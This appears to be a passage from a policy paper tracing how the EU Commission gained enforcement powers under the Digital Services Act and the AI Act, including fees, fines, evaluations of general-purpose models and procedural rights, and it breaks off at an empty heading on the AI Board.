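When the Commission opens formal proceedings against a platform, the coordinator in the platform's home country can no longer pursue the same infringement. The Commission can impose interim measures if waiting could cause serious damage to users. Before it finds against a company, it must send the company preliminary findings that set out the suspected infringement and the steps it is considering. The company can then see the file and has at least 14 days to reply.

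A company may offer commitments at this stage. If the Commission finds them sufficient, it makes them binding and closes the case without a fine, because it has not established an infringement. It can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments. Germany objected in 2021 that merely requiring companies to stop the misconduct would often be too mild to deter them. The Commission replied that it was following the system used in competition cases. If it does not accept commitments, the Commission can adopt a non-compliance decision, which orders the company to comply and may impose a fine.

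The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DSA, and up to 1% for giving incorrect or misleading information. If the company keeps failing to comply, daily penalties can reach 5% of its average daily turnover or income. A company that broke one of the special duties for the largest platforms must also draw up an action plan that includes an independent audit, and the Commission monitors whether the plan works.

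A company can challenge a fine in the General Court in Luxembourg, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. Unlike the Irish data protection authority, the Commission does not need a national court to confirm the fine first. During the negotiations, Ireland had told the Commission that an Irish coordinator would need a court order for interim measures that involved a penalty, and that this was "not likely to be a speedy process". Appeals can still delay payment, because companies may provide a bank guarantee instead while the case is pending.

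Experience with the GDPR may explain why the Commission became the supervisor, but most of these powers come from competition law. In its October note, Slovenia wrote that the Commission's powers under the DSA were "largely the same" as those in the DMA, which resembled those in Regulation 1/2003, the EU's main law on antitrust procedure. The Commission repeatedly cited that regulation when governments asked how interim measures or commitments would work.

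### The supervisory fee

Very large platforms and search engines pay for their own supervision. The negotiators added this fee in 2022; it was not in the 2020 proposal. Croatia had raised a similar idea in June 2021, when it asked whether companies could help fund the national coordinators, as they do in telecommunications.

Under Article 43, the Commission estimates each year what its supervision will cost and divides the sum among the designated services, mainly according to their number of users. No provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income from the previous year. A company that makes a loss therefore pays nothing, however many users it has. Meta complained that this left profitable companies with too large a share of the bill.

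Meta and TikTok challenged their first fees, for 2023, and in September 2025 the General Court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in those individual decisions. The Court held that the method was an essential part of the fee and belonged in a delegated act, a general measure to which Parliament and Council can object before it takes effect. The Court did not reject the fee itself, and it kept the annulled decisions in effect for up to 12 months so that the Commission could adopt the method properly.

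### What stayed national and which faults the design addresses

The home country still supervises every service below the threshold. For very large services, it shares enforcement of the ordinary duties, such as handling reports of illegal content, with the Commission, but it may act only if the Commission has not opened a case on the same infringement. According to Democracy Reporting International's *From Policy to Practice*, the national coordinators also receive users' complaints and certify outside bodies that help to apply the law. Ireland's coordinator is the media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, while a consumer authority enforces the rules on online marketplaces (Coimisiún na Meán, 2025).

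The most important cases no longer depend on one country's authority and courts. But Ireland remains heavily involved, because 13 of the first 19 designated services had their EU headquarters there, according to Coimisiún na Meán. Ireland's coordinator also decides which researchers may seek data from those services, and Buri and van Hoboken expected this task to overload it. Julian Jaursch, an expert on platform regulation, told The Irish Times (2024) that he saw a "risk of Ireland being a bottleneck again", though he thought a good Irish regulator could benefit all the others.

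The supervisory fee eases the shortage of resources only for the Commission. The coordinators still depend on their national governments for money, although the DSA requires those governments to provide enough. The Commission also follows one set of procedural rules for the whole EU, while coordinators use their powers under national law, so procedures for smaller services still differ between countries.

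The DSA does most to address the problem of a slow national authority that nobody can compel to act. The Commission can investigate a very large platform without waiting for a national authority's draft decision. The remedy is weaker for smaller services. If the coordinator in a service's home country does not respond properly to a request from another country, the board can refer the matter to the Commission, which can ask the coordinator to reconsider but cannot take over the case.

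No one can take over a case from the Commission. National coordinators may ask it to examine a very large platform, but the Commission decides whether to open proceedings, and the DSA sets no deadline for finishing them. The DSA therefore removes the risk that one national authority blocks a case, but it makes the whole EU dependent on the Commission's speed and priorities.

Those priorities may be political. Germany asked in 2021 why the DSA required national coordinators, but not the Commission, to be completely independent, and the Czech Republic raised a similar point. The Commission answered that the EU treaties already oblige it to be independent and forbid its members to take instructions from governments. Those rules protect it from national pressure but do not separate enforcement from its own political leadership. Buri and van Hoboken thought an independent EU regulator would be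 more appropriate, since independent authorities are the norm in data protection and media law. Calvet-Bademunt and Barata (2024), in *The Digital Services Act Meets the AI Act*, cite a Politico report that Thierry Breton, the commissioner then responsible for the DSA, wanted investigations into how X, formerly Twitter, was handling the Israel-Hamas conflict. The Commission opened those investigations within weeks.

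## How Commission enforcement entered the AI Act, 2021 to 2024

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 left enforcement of the AI Act to national authorities. A year later, two members of the European Parliament proposed letting the Commission take over large or neglected cases, but Parliament dropped the idea. In November 2023, a month before the final deal, Spain proposed that the Commission alone should supervise the providers of foundation models, which the final law calls general-purpose AI models.

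### The 2021 proposal

The Commission modelled its proposed rules for high-risk AI systems on EU product-safety law, under which manufacturers check that their products meet the requirements, in some cases with an outside body, and national market surveillance authorities look for dangerous products already on sale. Each member state could have as many of these authorities as it liked, according to Brookings' *Key enforcement issues of the AI Act should lead EU trilogue debate*. A European AI Board, chaired by the Commission, would advise the authorities.

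The Commission did give itself a power to settle disputes. If an authority in one country restricted an AI system, other countries had three months to object. The Commission would then decide, within nine months of the original notification, whether the restriction was justified. If it was, every country had to take the system off its market. This procedure also came from product-safety law. It covered only disputes over what an authority had done, so the Commission could not use it when no authority acted.

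The GDPR has a similar gap when a lead authority does nothing, but the AI proposal had no one-stop-shop. Any national authority could investigate an AI system on its own market, wherever the provider had its main establishment, so one slow authority could not have held up the others. The more likely problems were that 27 authorities would reach different conclusions or lack the staff to reach any.

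Criticism of the enforcement rules began early. AlgorithmWatch's *Draft AI Act*, a response to the Commission's consultation, called for stronger enforcement. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, traced many of the proposal's flaws to the EU's template for product rules and to the Act's legal basis.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), which had calculated the 98% figure for unresolved Irish cases, explicitly drew the comparison with the GDPR in *Flaws in ex-post enforcement in the AI Act*, a letter to the Commission dated 15 February 2022. The Commission had estimated that each member state might need between 1 and 25 full-time staff, or 27 to 675 across the EU. ICCL thought experience with the GDPR showed that this was far too few. It also expected authorities to struggle to investigate opaque systems and to recruit experts. Finally, it worried that companies outside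 the EU, which would have to appoint a representative in one member state, might choose one with a lax authority, a practice known as forum shopping. That risk was smaller than under the GDPR, because authorities in other member states would have kept their power to act.

ICCL recommended that the Commission reconvene its expert group on AI to study the GDPR's record and consider an expert support service at EU level, possibly attached to the AI Board. It did not ask for Commission enforcement.

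### The draft report of April 2022

Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, led Parliament's work on the AI Act as co-rapporteurs. Their draft report of 20 April 2022 (document PE731.563) contained the amendments on which they could easily agree. Benifei and Tudorache (2022), in *Draft Report on the proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament*, added a chapter on enforcement at EU level, made up of Articles 68a to 68i. Under Article 68a, the Commission could open proceedings on its own initiative or on the AI Board's recommendation in any of three situations:

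1. The Commission or the Board had sufficient reason to believe that an AI system was infringing the law on a "widespread" scale.
2. They had sufficient reason to believe that an AI system presented a risk that affected, or was likely to affect, at least 45 million citizens in the EU.
3. There was a suspicion that an AI system had infringed the law in two or more member states, and the authorities there had taken no action.

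Rosenauer's summary for the consultancy PwC, *The Draft Report for the Artificial Intelligence Act*, merges the first two situations, but in the draft either would have been enough. For the third, the draft's article requires inaction in two member states, while the explanatory statement at the end gives the number as three.

Once the Commission opened proceedings, the national authority had to stop its own investigation and hand over its file. The Commission could then demand information within 15 days, interview people who consented and make unannounced inspections, on site or remotely. It could reverse-engineer an AI system, test its data and algorithms, and request its source code. Before finding an infringement, it had to send the company preliminary findings. It could then order the company to comply, and restrict the system or ban it from the market if the company did not. It could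 also impose interim measures in urgent cases, and it could issue fines, including up to 2% of turnover for obstructing an investigation.

The co-rapporteurs said the mechanism was "based on the model of the Digital Services Act", with changes to suit a law on AI. It aimed to address "some of the enforcement problems that have been observed in other governance setups". They added that the Commission should have the powers of a market surveillance authority under the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation.

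The text supports both acknowledgements. The figure of 45 million is the DSA's threshold for very large platforms, and no other source explains it as well. The DSA applies that figure to monthly users, but the draft report would have required the Commission or the Board to estimate how many people a risk might affect, and it gave no method for doing so. The preliminary findings also follow the DSA, while reverse engineering and the power to remove a system from the market come from product law. The first situation has a third source, the EU's 2017 regulation on cooperation between consumer authorities, which already used the term "widespread infringement".

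The co-rapporteurs, Benifei and Tudorache, borrowed only part of the DSA's division of powers. Three days after the date of their report, the DSA's negotiators agreed that the Commission alone would enforce the largest platforms' special duties. The co-rapporteurs proposed no such exclusive powers, and their mechanism was closer to the DSA's rule for those platforms' ordinary duties, under which a national authority may act until the Commission opens a case.

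The "other governance setups" probably include the GDPR. ICCL had made that comparison two months earlier, and a mechanism for cases where national authorities fail to act fits the best-known complaint about the Irish data protection authority. The passage does not name the GDPR, although the co-rapporteurs mention it elsewhere in the statement as a law with which the AI Act should be aligned. As in the Council's DSA negotiations, they may have avoided criticising a particular authority in an official document. The phrase could also cover weak market surveillance of ordinary products.

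This document was a proposal by two members of Parliament. Parliament adopted its position only on 14 June 2023, after thousands of amendments. Some accounts, including CR-online's *European Parliament adopts its position on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), wrongly present the proposal as Parliament's adopted position.

The draft report also covered AI systems with a particular use, not the general models on which they are built. In September 2022 Tudorache still thought that a company that only wrote general-purpose code should not be regulated until someone gave the code a risky purpose. The powers proposed for the Commission in April 2022 were therefore not meant for the developers of general-purpose models that it now supervises.

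### ICCL's influence on the draft

ICCL (2022) claimed on 5 May that the draft report had taken up most of its enforcement recommendations. The claim is strongest for the inspection powers. The 2019 market surveillance regulation already provided for unannounced on-site inspections and reverse engineering. ICCL had asked the Commission to extend these powers to AI and to add remote inspections, and the draft report contained all three. The inclusion of remote inspections is good evidence of influence because ICCL had proposed them as an addition to the existing rules.

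ICCL had also asked for a right to complain, with deadlines for the authorities. This demand was less distinctive, since the EU's data protection authorities had also criticised the lack of a complaints procedure. Article 68j of the draft gave national authorities three months to send a preliminary response and six months to decide, whereas the GDPR sets no deadline for completing an investigation.

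ICCL's claim that Parliament accepted its recommendations is weakest for the Commission's power to open cases. ICCL counted stronger EU-level enforcement among those recommendations, but its February letter had suggested only expert support at that level. It had wanted national authorities to have the inspection powers, and it complained in May that the draft gave them only to the Commission. ICCL may well have persuaded the co-rapporteurs that the GDPR's problems would recur, but the solution they chose came from the DSA.

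### From Commission proceedings to a coordinating office

In November 2022 the co-rapporteurs circulated a different plan. Competition Policy International's *MEPs Push For New Office To Enforce The EU's AI Rulebook*, citing Euractiv, describes an AI Office that would replace the AI Board and have its own legal personality, funding and staff. It would be independent of the Commission but accountable to Parliament and the Council. It would support national authorities and the Commission in cross-border cases, train national staff and provide technical expertise. If authorities seriously disagreed about who should handle a case, the office would issue a binding decision within three months.

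This plan resembled the GDPR's arrangements more than the DSA's. Like the European Data Protection Board, but unlike the DSA's board, the office would have been able to bind national authorities in a dispute. The co-rapporteurs may have been reacting against the GDPR, but their plan kept this feature of it.

Conservative members of Parliament objected to an AI agency for budgetary reasons. In *The case for an EU AI Agency*, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance later acknowledged those concerns but considered an agency essential and thought it could help small companies innovate.

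The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, keeping enforcement with the member states. According to *A Deeper Look into the EU AI Act Trilogues* (Waem and Demircan, 2023), the Council limited the AI Board to a forum for consultation among the member states.

By the time Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, little remained of the Commission's proposed powers. Each member state would have a single national supervisory authority for most purposes, and Brookings describes the AI Office as an advisory and coordinating body. Parliament's text kept the unannounced and remote inspections but gave them to the national authorities, as ICCL had wanted. It also kept the figure of 45 million in Article 66a, under which a suspected infringement affecting that many people could lead to a joint investigation by several national authorities. The AI Office would coordinate the investigation,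 but the national authorities would keep the investigative powers.

| Text | Enforcement for AI systems | Enforcement for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | National authorities | No separate rules |
| Draft report, April 2022 | National authorities; Commission may take over some cases | No separate rules |
| Council position, December 2022 | National authorities | No separate rules for models |
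| Parliament position, June 2023 | National authorities; AI Office coordinates | National authorities; AI Office monitors |
| Spanish texts, November 2023 | National authorities | Commission |
| Final Act, June 2024 | Mostly national authorities | Commission alone |

According to Waem and Demircan, none of the institutions had sought to make the AI Act a law that the EU itself enforces. The negotiators introduced the Commission's present role during the trilogues, for a different set of rules, so it did not develop continuously from the April 2022 draft.

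### How the Commission came to supervise models

Those rules did not exist in 2021. *The Frontiers of Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Lin, 2024) gives two accounts of how they came about. Peter Ide-Kostic, a parliamentary official who worked on AI, says that Parliament concentrated on AI systems until the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 exposed the omission. Tudorache recalls that the negotiators had decided on a special regime for foundation models about a month before the release, which then helped them define the duties. Either way, the need for the new rules became clear only after the April 2022 draft report.

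Foundation models also fitted badly into a system designed for products. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that the mechanisms of EU product-safety law depend on specific uses. A market surveillance authority for medical devices or toys can judge an AI system in its own field, but a general-purpose model is not limited to one field.

On 7 November 2023 Spain, which then chaired the Council, proposed giving the Commission exclusive powers to investigate and enforce certain duties of foundation-model providers. Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) reports that the Commission would be able to act on its own initiative or after a complaint, demand access to a model, order a provider to comply and impose sanctions. For the most capable models, it would have to use "red teams", groups that imitate attackers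 to find weaknesses. Digital Watch's *EU Council's Spanish presidency proposes governance framework for AI foundation models* adds that the framework would include a scientific panel.

The division of labour was not yet settled. Two weeks later, IAPP's *European Parliament tackles governance angle of proposed AI Act* (2023) described a compromise in which an AI Office would oversee enforcement but EU countries would carry out its tasks.

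Spain told the other governments in a Council of the EU note of 28 November that any new rules for general-purpose models would require "a new more centralised system of oversight and enforcement". It wrote that the AI Office would have links with the scientific community and would become an international reference point as the first body in the world with powers to enforce such rules. Spain proposed placing the office inside the Commission to make the most effective use of resources.

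In the note, Spain called the national market surveillance system "well-functioning", promised to preserve it for AI systems, and offered national governments a stronger coordinating role through the AI Board. Spain was trying to win the governments' consent, so it had good reason to praise their authorities and reassure them. Still, it argued that models needed new arrangements because the rules for them were new, not because national enforcement had failed.

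The Commission supported the plan in public. Eunews (2023) reported on 6 December, the day the last round of negotiations began, that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen wanted an AI Office to supervise the most advanced models and enforce common rules for them in all 27 member states. She also wanted it to cooperate with similar bodies around the world. The negotiators reached a deal during the night of 8 to 9 December.

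### The AI Office and Article 88

The Commission set up the AI Office before the AI Act passed. Digital Watch's *European Commission to establish European AI Office for EU AI Act enforcement* reports that a draft of the decision placed the office inside the Commission with its own budget line, while officials were still discussing how much autonomy it should have. The Commission adopted the decision in January 2024. According to Steptoe's *The EU AI Office Is Established*, it took effect on 21 February, three weeks before Parliament approved the Act.

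The new office had the name that Parliament had used, but it was part of DG Connect, the Commission department that also enforces the DSA, and not the independent legal entity that Parliament had wanted. In an interview that Lin published, Tudorache said the negotiators chose this arrangement because they expected difficulty finding experts who would accept public-sector salaries, and because the Commission already had teams for the DSA and the Digital Markets Act (DMA). He still described the office as autonomous and said that Parliament had insisted on a dedicated budget line.

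Roberto Viola, the head of DG Connect, similarly said that the AI Office, with a staff of around 100, would work alongside the department's supercomputing branch and the DSA and DMA teams, which had many experts in algorithms (ERA Portal Austria (2024)). The Commission's decision, reproduced in AALEP's *The European Artificial Intelligence Office*, also provides for full coordination between supervision under the DSA and the AI Act.

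By 2023 the Commission had gained staff and experience through the DSA that it lacked when it proposed the AI Act in 2021. This is the DSA's clearest influence on the final arrangement. If the GDPR's record helped bring about the Commission's powers under the DSA, it also contributed indirectly to the choice of the Commission as an enforcer of the AI Act, even if nobody negotiating the rules for models had the GDPR in mind.

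Article 88 of the final Act gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the chapter on general-purpose models, and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. According to Recital 162, the purpose is to make the best use of centralised expertise and synergies at EU level. The recital does not mention the GDPR, slow national authorities or cross-border delay. Its stated reason closely matches Tudorache's explanation and Spain's argument about resources, so there is little reason to think that the legislators wrote it afterwards to conceal a different motive.

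### What the negotiators said about the GDPR

Tudorache spoke about the GDPR more directly in interviews than he and Benifei had in their draft report. One interview took place at CSIS, a Washington think tank, on 19 September 2022 (the date is from Romanians of DC's event notice, *The European Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence with MEP Dragoș Tudorache*, 2022). In the transcript, CSIS's *The European Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence with MEP Dragos Tudorache*, the interviewer asked how experience with the GDPR had informed the design of the AI Act. Tudorache began with governance, saying that companies had had "very different experiences from one member state to another" and that those active in several countries had received conflicting interpretations of the law.

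This is direct evidence that a leading negotiator connected the GDPR with central enforcement. Earlier in the interview, he had said that leaving the AI Act to national authorities would fragment its application and create uncertainty for developers. But he drew a different lesson than the one usually attributed to the AI Act's drafters. He worried that inconsistency would burden companies, while ICCL worried that large companies escaped enforcement altogether. He did not mention Ireland, delay or unresolved cases. He was also talking about the whole AI Act, most of which national authorities ended up enforcing anyway.

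His 2024 remarks to Lin's journal are narrower still. This time he was explaining why national regulators would have to apply the rules for high-risk systems consistently. He hoped the AI Act would "avoid some of the mistakes that we did with the GDPR", by which he again meant fragmentation between member states. He had just said that the AI Office had exclusive competence over foundation models, but he did not give the GDPR as the reason for that.

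Later in the same interview he called the use of technical standards "the one thing that we did differently from the GDPR". Standards bodies would write detailed specifications so that companies could check their own compliance. He was speaking casually and not listing every difference, but he probably would not have said this if he had regarded Commission enforcement as the main lesson of the GDPR.

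Waem and Demircan thought legislators clearly wanted to learn from both competition and data protection enforcement. They cited Tudorache's statement that "no Member State alone would be able to properly handle big companies". This is compatible with their reading, but the part they quote doesn't mention either body of law. Tudorache's argument there is about the power of the companies, and it would apply even if the GDPR had worked well.

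### Other explanations for central supervision

The size and small number of model providers help to explain the choice. A few companies develop the most advanced models and offer them throughout the EU, so 27 national supervisors would duplicate much of each other's work. Tudorache and von der Leyen both made similar arguments. But Article 88 covers every provider of general-purpose models, including small European companies, while the DSA leaves services below its size threshold to national authorities. The negotiators could also have left smaller model providers to their home countries, which suggests that company size was not their only concern.

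Scarce expertise is a better-documented reason for central governance. Tudorache cited it at CSIS in 2022, before the negotiators had settled on any rules for models, and it appears again in recital 162. Brookings used Germany to show how hard national recruitment could be. German ministries were struggling to hire for their data science labs, and the country's leading graduate programme in data science for public policy admitted only 20 students a year.

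The shortage of experts explains why the EU would pool specialists, but not why it would give the Commission exclusive powers. ICCL and Brookings worried about the same shortage, but ICCL suggested expert support at EU level, and Brookings saw advantages in concentrating expertise in one authority per country. An EU office could also have lent its specialists to national authorities, as Parliament intended its proposed AI Office to do.

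Competition law offers an older model of Commission enforcement. Under Regulation 1/2003, national competition authorities lose competence over a case when the Commission opens proceedings. The April 2022 draft report used the same rule, although it credited the DSA, which had taken much of its procedure from competition law. Article 88 goes further, because national AI authorities cannot enforce the chapter on models, whereas national competition authorities can bring their own cases under EU law. The DMA is a closer precedent, since the Commission is its sole enforcer. Tudorache and Viola both mentioned the DMA alongside the DSA, but as a source of staff rather than legal design.

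Governments also had less to give up than under the DSA, because no national authority supervised model providers in 2023. The DSA had required the Council to take supervision of the largest platforms away from home authorities, whose role Ireland and its allies had defended. Under the AI Act, governments could give the Commission a new task and keep everything the 2021 proposal had assigned to their own authorities. This may be why negotiators agreed on exclusive Commission powers within about a month of Spain's proposal, even though Parliament had dropped the limited powers in the draft report of April 2022.

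## The Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose AI models

Model providers have had duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. All providers must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Most must also keep technical documentation and inform the companies that build on their models. If a model counts as having systemic risk, its provider must also test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against attack. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs an online guide to the AI Act.

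Articles 88 to 94 give the Commission powers to investigate providers and demand changes, and Article 101 allows it to fine them. The Commission set the procedure itself, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). *Enforcement of AI models' rules in preparation by EU Commission* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission was drafting these rules in December 2025 by "drawing on precedents". The Commission took comments on a draft from 12 March to 9 April 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The final version entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers began to apply.

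### How a case begins

Suppose that in September 2026 an American company releases a model that counts as having systemic risk, and a Polish company builds a customer-service tool on it. The Polish engineers find that the model readily helps users break into computer networks. The documentation they received doesn't mention this.

The Polish company is a "downstream provider", a company that builds an AI system on a model, so Article 89 gives it a right to complain. It has to describe the facts, name the provisions it thinks the American company broke and explain why. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), it can complain in any official EU language, but not anonymously. The Commission promises to examine the complaint but sets no deadline for a decision.

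A member of the public who used the Polish tool could not complain this way. The European Commission's separate complaints tool for the public covers AI systems but not the duties of model providers. The Future of Life Institute suggests going through a national market surveillance authority instead. Anyone may complain to one about a breach of the Act, and Article 88 lets the authority ask the Commission to use its powers if it needs this for its own work. The institute accepts that nobody has yet tested whether this right to complain extends to models. People who work with a provider can also report it anonymously through a whistleblower tool.

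The Commission's AI Office monitors providers, including whether they follow an approved code of practice. Under Recital 162, when monitoring reveals a possible infringement, the Office should investigate on its own initiative, without waiting for a complaint.

### The scientific panel

The scientific panel can also issue alerts. According to the European Commission, it consists of 60 independent experts. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* gives 1 June 2026 as the date the Commission appointed them. They advise the AI Office and national authorities on the risks of models, how to evaluate models, and which ones to classify as having systemic risk.

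Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. At least a simple majority of the panel's members must support the alert. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, as the Future of Life Institute explains.

The panel's access to evidence is weaker. If it wants the American company's test results, it has to send the Commission a reasoned request, and the Commission may then ask the company for them. Recital 163 presents this as a way to equip the panel for its work, but it makes the panel depend on the Commission for confidential information about the risks it is supposed to warn the Commission about. Without that information, the panel would have to rely on published research and its members' own tests.

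### Documents and access to the model

The AI Office will normally talk to a provider first. The European Commission calls these "technical compliance dialogues" its "first tool of choice", and says it may use its formal powers where the dialogues are not enough.

If dialogue with the provider fails, the Commission can use Article 91 to request the documentation the provider was already required to write, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline of the request, and warn the provider about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

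Suppose the American company's documents describe tests for hacking ability, but only on an early version of the model. The AI Office can then evaluate the finished model under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may do this to check ordinary compliance only if the documents were insufficient, but it can investigate a systemic risk without requesting documents first.

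Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces, which let outside software send queries to a model, and access to source code. The implementing regulation also lets the Commission ask for the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and for access to the infrastructure on which it runs. The Commission can ask to inspect and modify the system's state during use, and it can demand any level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, because a provider that could read those logs could learn the tests and prepare its next model for them.

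The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It can pick members of the scientific panel directly or recruit others through an open call. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation does not automatically exclude people with such contracts, which is probably sensible in a field where many specialists have worked for the companies. The provider can challenge an expert's independence.

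### Measures, commitments and urgent cases

If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, such as a model being dangerously good at hacking, Article 93 allows the Commission to request measures to reduce the risk. The Commission may also request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can fine a provider that refuses these requests.

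The article is oddly structured. It lets the Commission request steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the general duties of model providers, but does not mention Article 55, which contains the extra duties for systemic risk. Read literally, it lets the Commission demand better risk management from the American company only after an evaluation. Yet taking the model off the market requires no evaluation, although, like any measure under the article, it must be "necessary and appropriate".

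The American company might offer commitments instead, for example to add safeguards and limit who can use the model. The Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Only providers of models with systemic risk can offer commitments, and only for measures that reduce such a risk. If the company breaks a commitment, the Commission can reopen the proceedings under the implementing regulation. Unlike the DSA, Article 101 does not list a broken commitment as a ground for a fine.

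In urgent cases, the implementing regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do so only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and evidence that appears at first sight to show an infringement.

This power may be legally vulnerable, because Articles 88 to 94 and 101 do not mention interim measures. They authorise the Commission to adopt detailed arrangements for evaluations, and detailed arrangements and safeguards for proceedings that may end in a fine. A provider could argue that a ban on its product is more than a procedural detail. The General Court's 2025 ruling on the DSA fees shows that EU judges care whether the Commission has used the right kind of act. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a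 model, and that the regulation only sets out how to do so urgently.

### The fine and the provider's defence

If the Commission is considering a fine, it opens proceedings and sends the company its preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It can see every document that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the rest of the file in full if they agree not to pass the contents on. Neither the company nor these advisers can see the Commission's correspondence with the panel, the AI Board and national authorities. Before the Commission drops a case that began with the Polish company's complaint, it must let the Polish company comment.

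Article 101 gives four grounds for a fine: breaking the relevant provisions of the Act, failing to answer a request for information properly, refusing to take a measure the Commission requests, and denying it access to the model. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the American company had a turnover of €10 billion, it could be fined up to €300 million, half the maximum under the DSA. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million could therefore be fined up to three-quarters of that amount, though Article 101 also requires fines to be proportionate.

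These amounts match the maximum fines that national authorities can impose on companies that break the Act's main rules for AI systems, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Zooming in on AI*. They do not come from the DSA. The GDPR also sets its maximum fines as a fixed amount or a percentage of turnover, whichever is higher.

The company can challenge a fine before the EU courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each step in the investigation restarts that period, up to a total of ten years plus any time spent in court. Neither the Act nor the implementing regulation sets a deadline for finishing an investigation. The Irish authority's inquiry into Google, which took more than six years, would have fitted within the ten-year limit.

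### What the negotiators copied from the DSA and what they left out

| Step | DSA, largest platforms | AI Act, model providers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who opens a case | Commission, on its own initiative or after a national coordinator's request | Commission, on its own initiative or after a complaint, a panel alert or a national authority's request | Adapted |
| Requests for information | To the company and others who may know of the infringement | To the model provider | Adapted |
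| Inspections | At business premises | None | Missing |
| Technical access | Databases and algorithms | The model, including code and weights | Adapted |
| Interim measures | In the law itself, for a set period | Only in the implementing regulation, with no set period | Adapted |
| Commitments | On any relevant duty | Only to reduce systemic risks | Adapted |
| Outside audits | At least yearly, at the company's expense | None; the Commission may appoint experts for an evaluation | Missing |
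| Access for researchers | Vetted researchers can obtain data | None | Missing |
| Funding | Annual fee from the companies | No fee | Missing |
| Time to answer findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days | Adapted |
| Maximum fine | 6% of turnover | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Different scale |
| Daily penalties | Up to 5% of average daily turnover or income | None | Missing |
| Removal from the market | Temporary restriction through a national authority and court, as a last resort | Restriction, withdrawal or recall at the Commission's request | Product-safety law |
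| Publication | Commission must publish its main decisions | No duty to publish | Missing |

Judging by the wording, the drafters almost certainly worked from the DSA. Articles 88 to 94 of the AI Act are headed "Supervision, investigation, enforcement and monitoring in respect of providers of general-purpose AI models". The heading of the equivalent DSA section differs only in the kind of provider it names. Article 89 of the AI Act lets the AI Office "take the necessary actions to monitor the effective implementation and compliance with this Regulation". Article 72 of the DSA gives the Commission the same power in the same words.

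The DSA's influence is clearest in the list of what a panel alert must contain. The list closely follows Article 65 of the DSA, under which national coordinators can ask the Commission to look into a platform. Both lists require a point of contact, the facts and the reasons for suspicion, and end with any other relevant information, including "information gathered on its own initiative". That phrase suits a regulator with its own investigators much better than a panel that has to ask the Commission for documents, and the drafters probably kept it because it was already in the DSA.

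Article 101 contains another leftover. It covers how to set the amount of a "fine or periodic penalty payment" but gives the Commission no power to impose periodic payments. The phrase could have come from either the DSA or competition law, which both grant that power. The rule that companies "remain fully responsible" for information their lawyers supply could also have come from either, since it appears in both the DSA and Regulation 1/2003 on antitrust procedure.

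The implementing regulation also follows the DSA. Its rules on limitation periods are almost identical to the DSA's, and both let the Commission investigate before it formally opens proceedings. The DSA was therefore very probably among the "precedents" that Bertuzzi mentioned.

This evidence shows that the drafters used the DSA as a template once they had chosen the Commission as supervisor. It is much weaker evidence of why they chose the Commission, and some of the omissions are hard to reconcile with the idea that they were mainly reacting to the GDPR. Critics had complained for years that data protection authorities were short of money, and the DSA's supervisory fee solved that problem for the Commission. Negotiators thinking mainly of the GDPR's record would have had good reason to copy the fee, but the AI Act omits it. The negotiators may have run out of time, since Spain proposed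 Commission supervision only a month before the final deal.

The lack of inspections is also surprising, because the draft report of April 2022 had included unannounced ones. Access to the model partly makes up for this, as evaluators can learn more about a model's abilities by testing it than by visiting an office. But testing cannot reveal what managers knew about a danger before release, so the Commission has to rely on the documents the company hands over.

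The public also gets less information than under the DSA. Platforms must give vetted researchers data for studying systemic risks, but model providers have no similar duty to give outsiders access to their models. Because the Commission does not have to publish its decisions on models, a provider could also accept restrictions without its users learning why.

### What comes from product-safety law

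Under the DSA, the Commission can have a platform blocked only after it has exhausted its other powers, and must then go through the authority in the platform's home country and a national court. The AI Act gives it a much more direct power, drawn from product-safety law, to have a model withdrawn or recalled.

Article 94 of the AI Act gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, which normally requires an authority to hear a company before acting against one of its products. These rights matter when the Commission is considering measures other than a fine, because the 21-day period for a written reply applies only to fines.

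Product remedies work better for some models than for others. A company that runs its model on its own servers can withdraw it quickly. But if the company has published the weights, anyone who downloaded them can keep using the model, and a recall would achieve little.

### The AI Board

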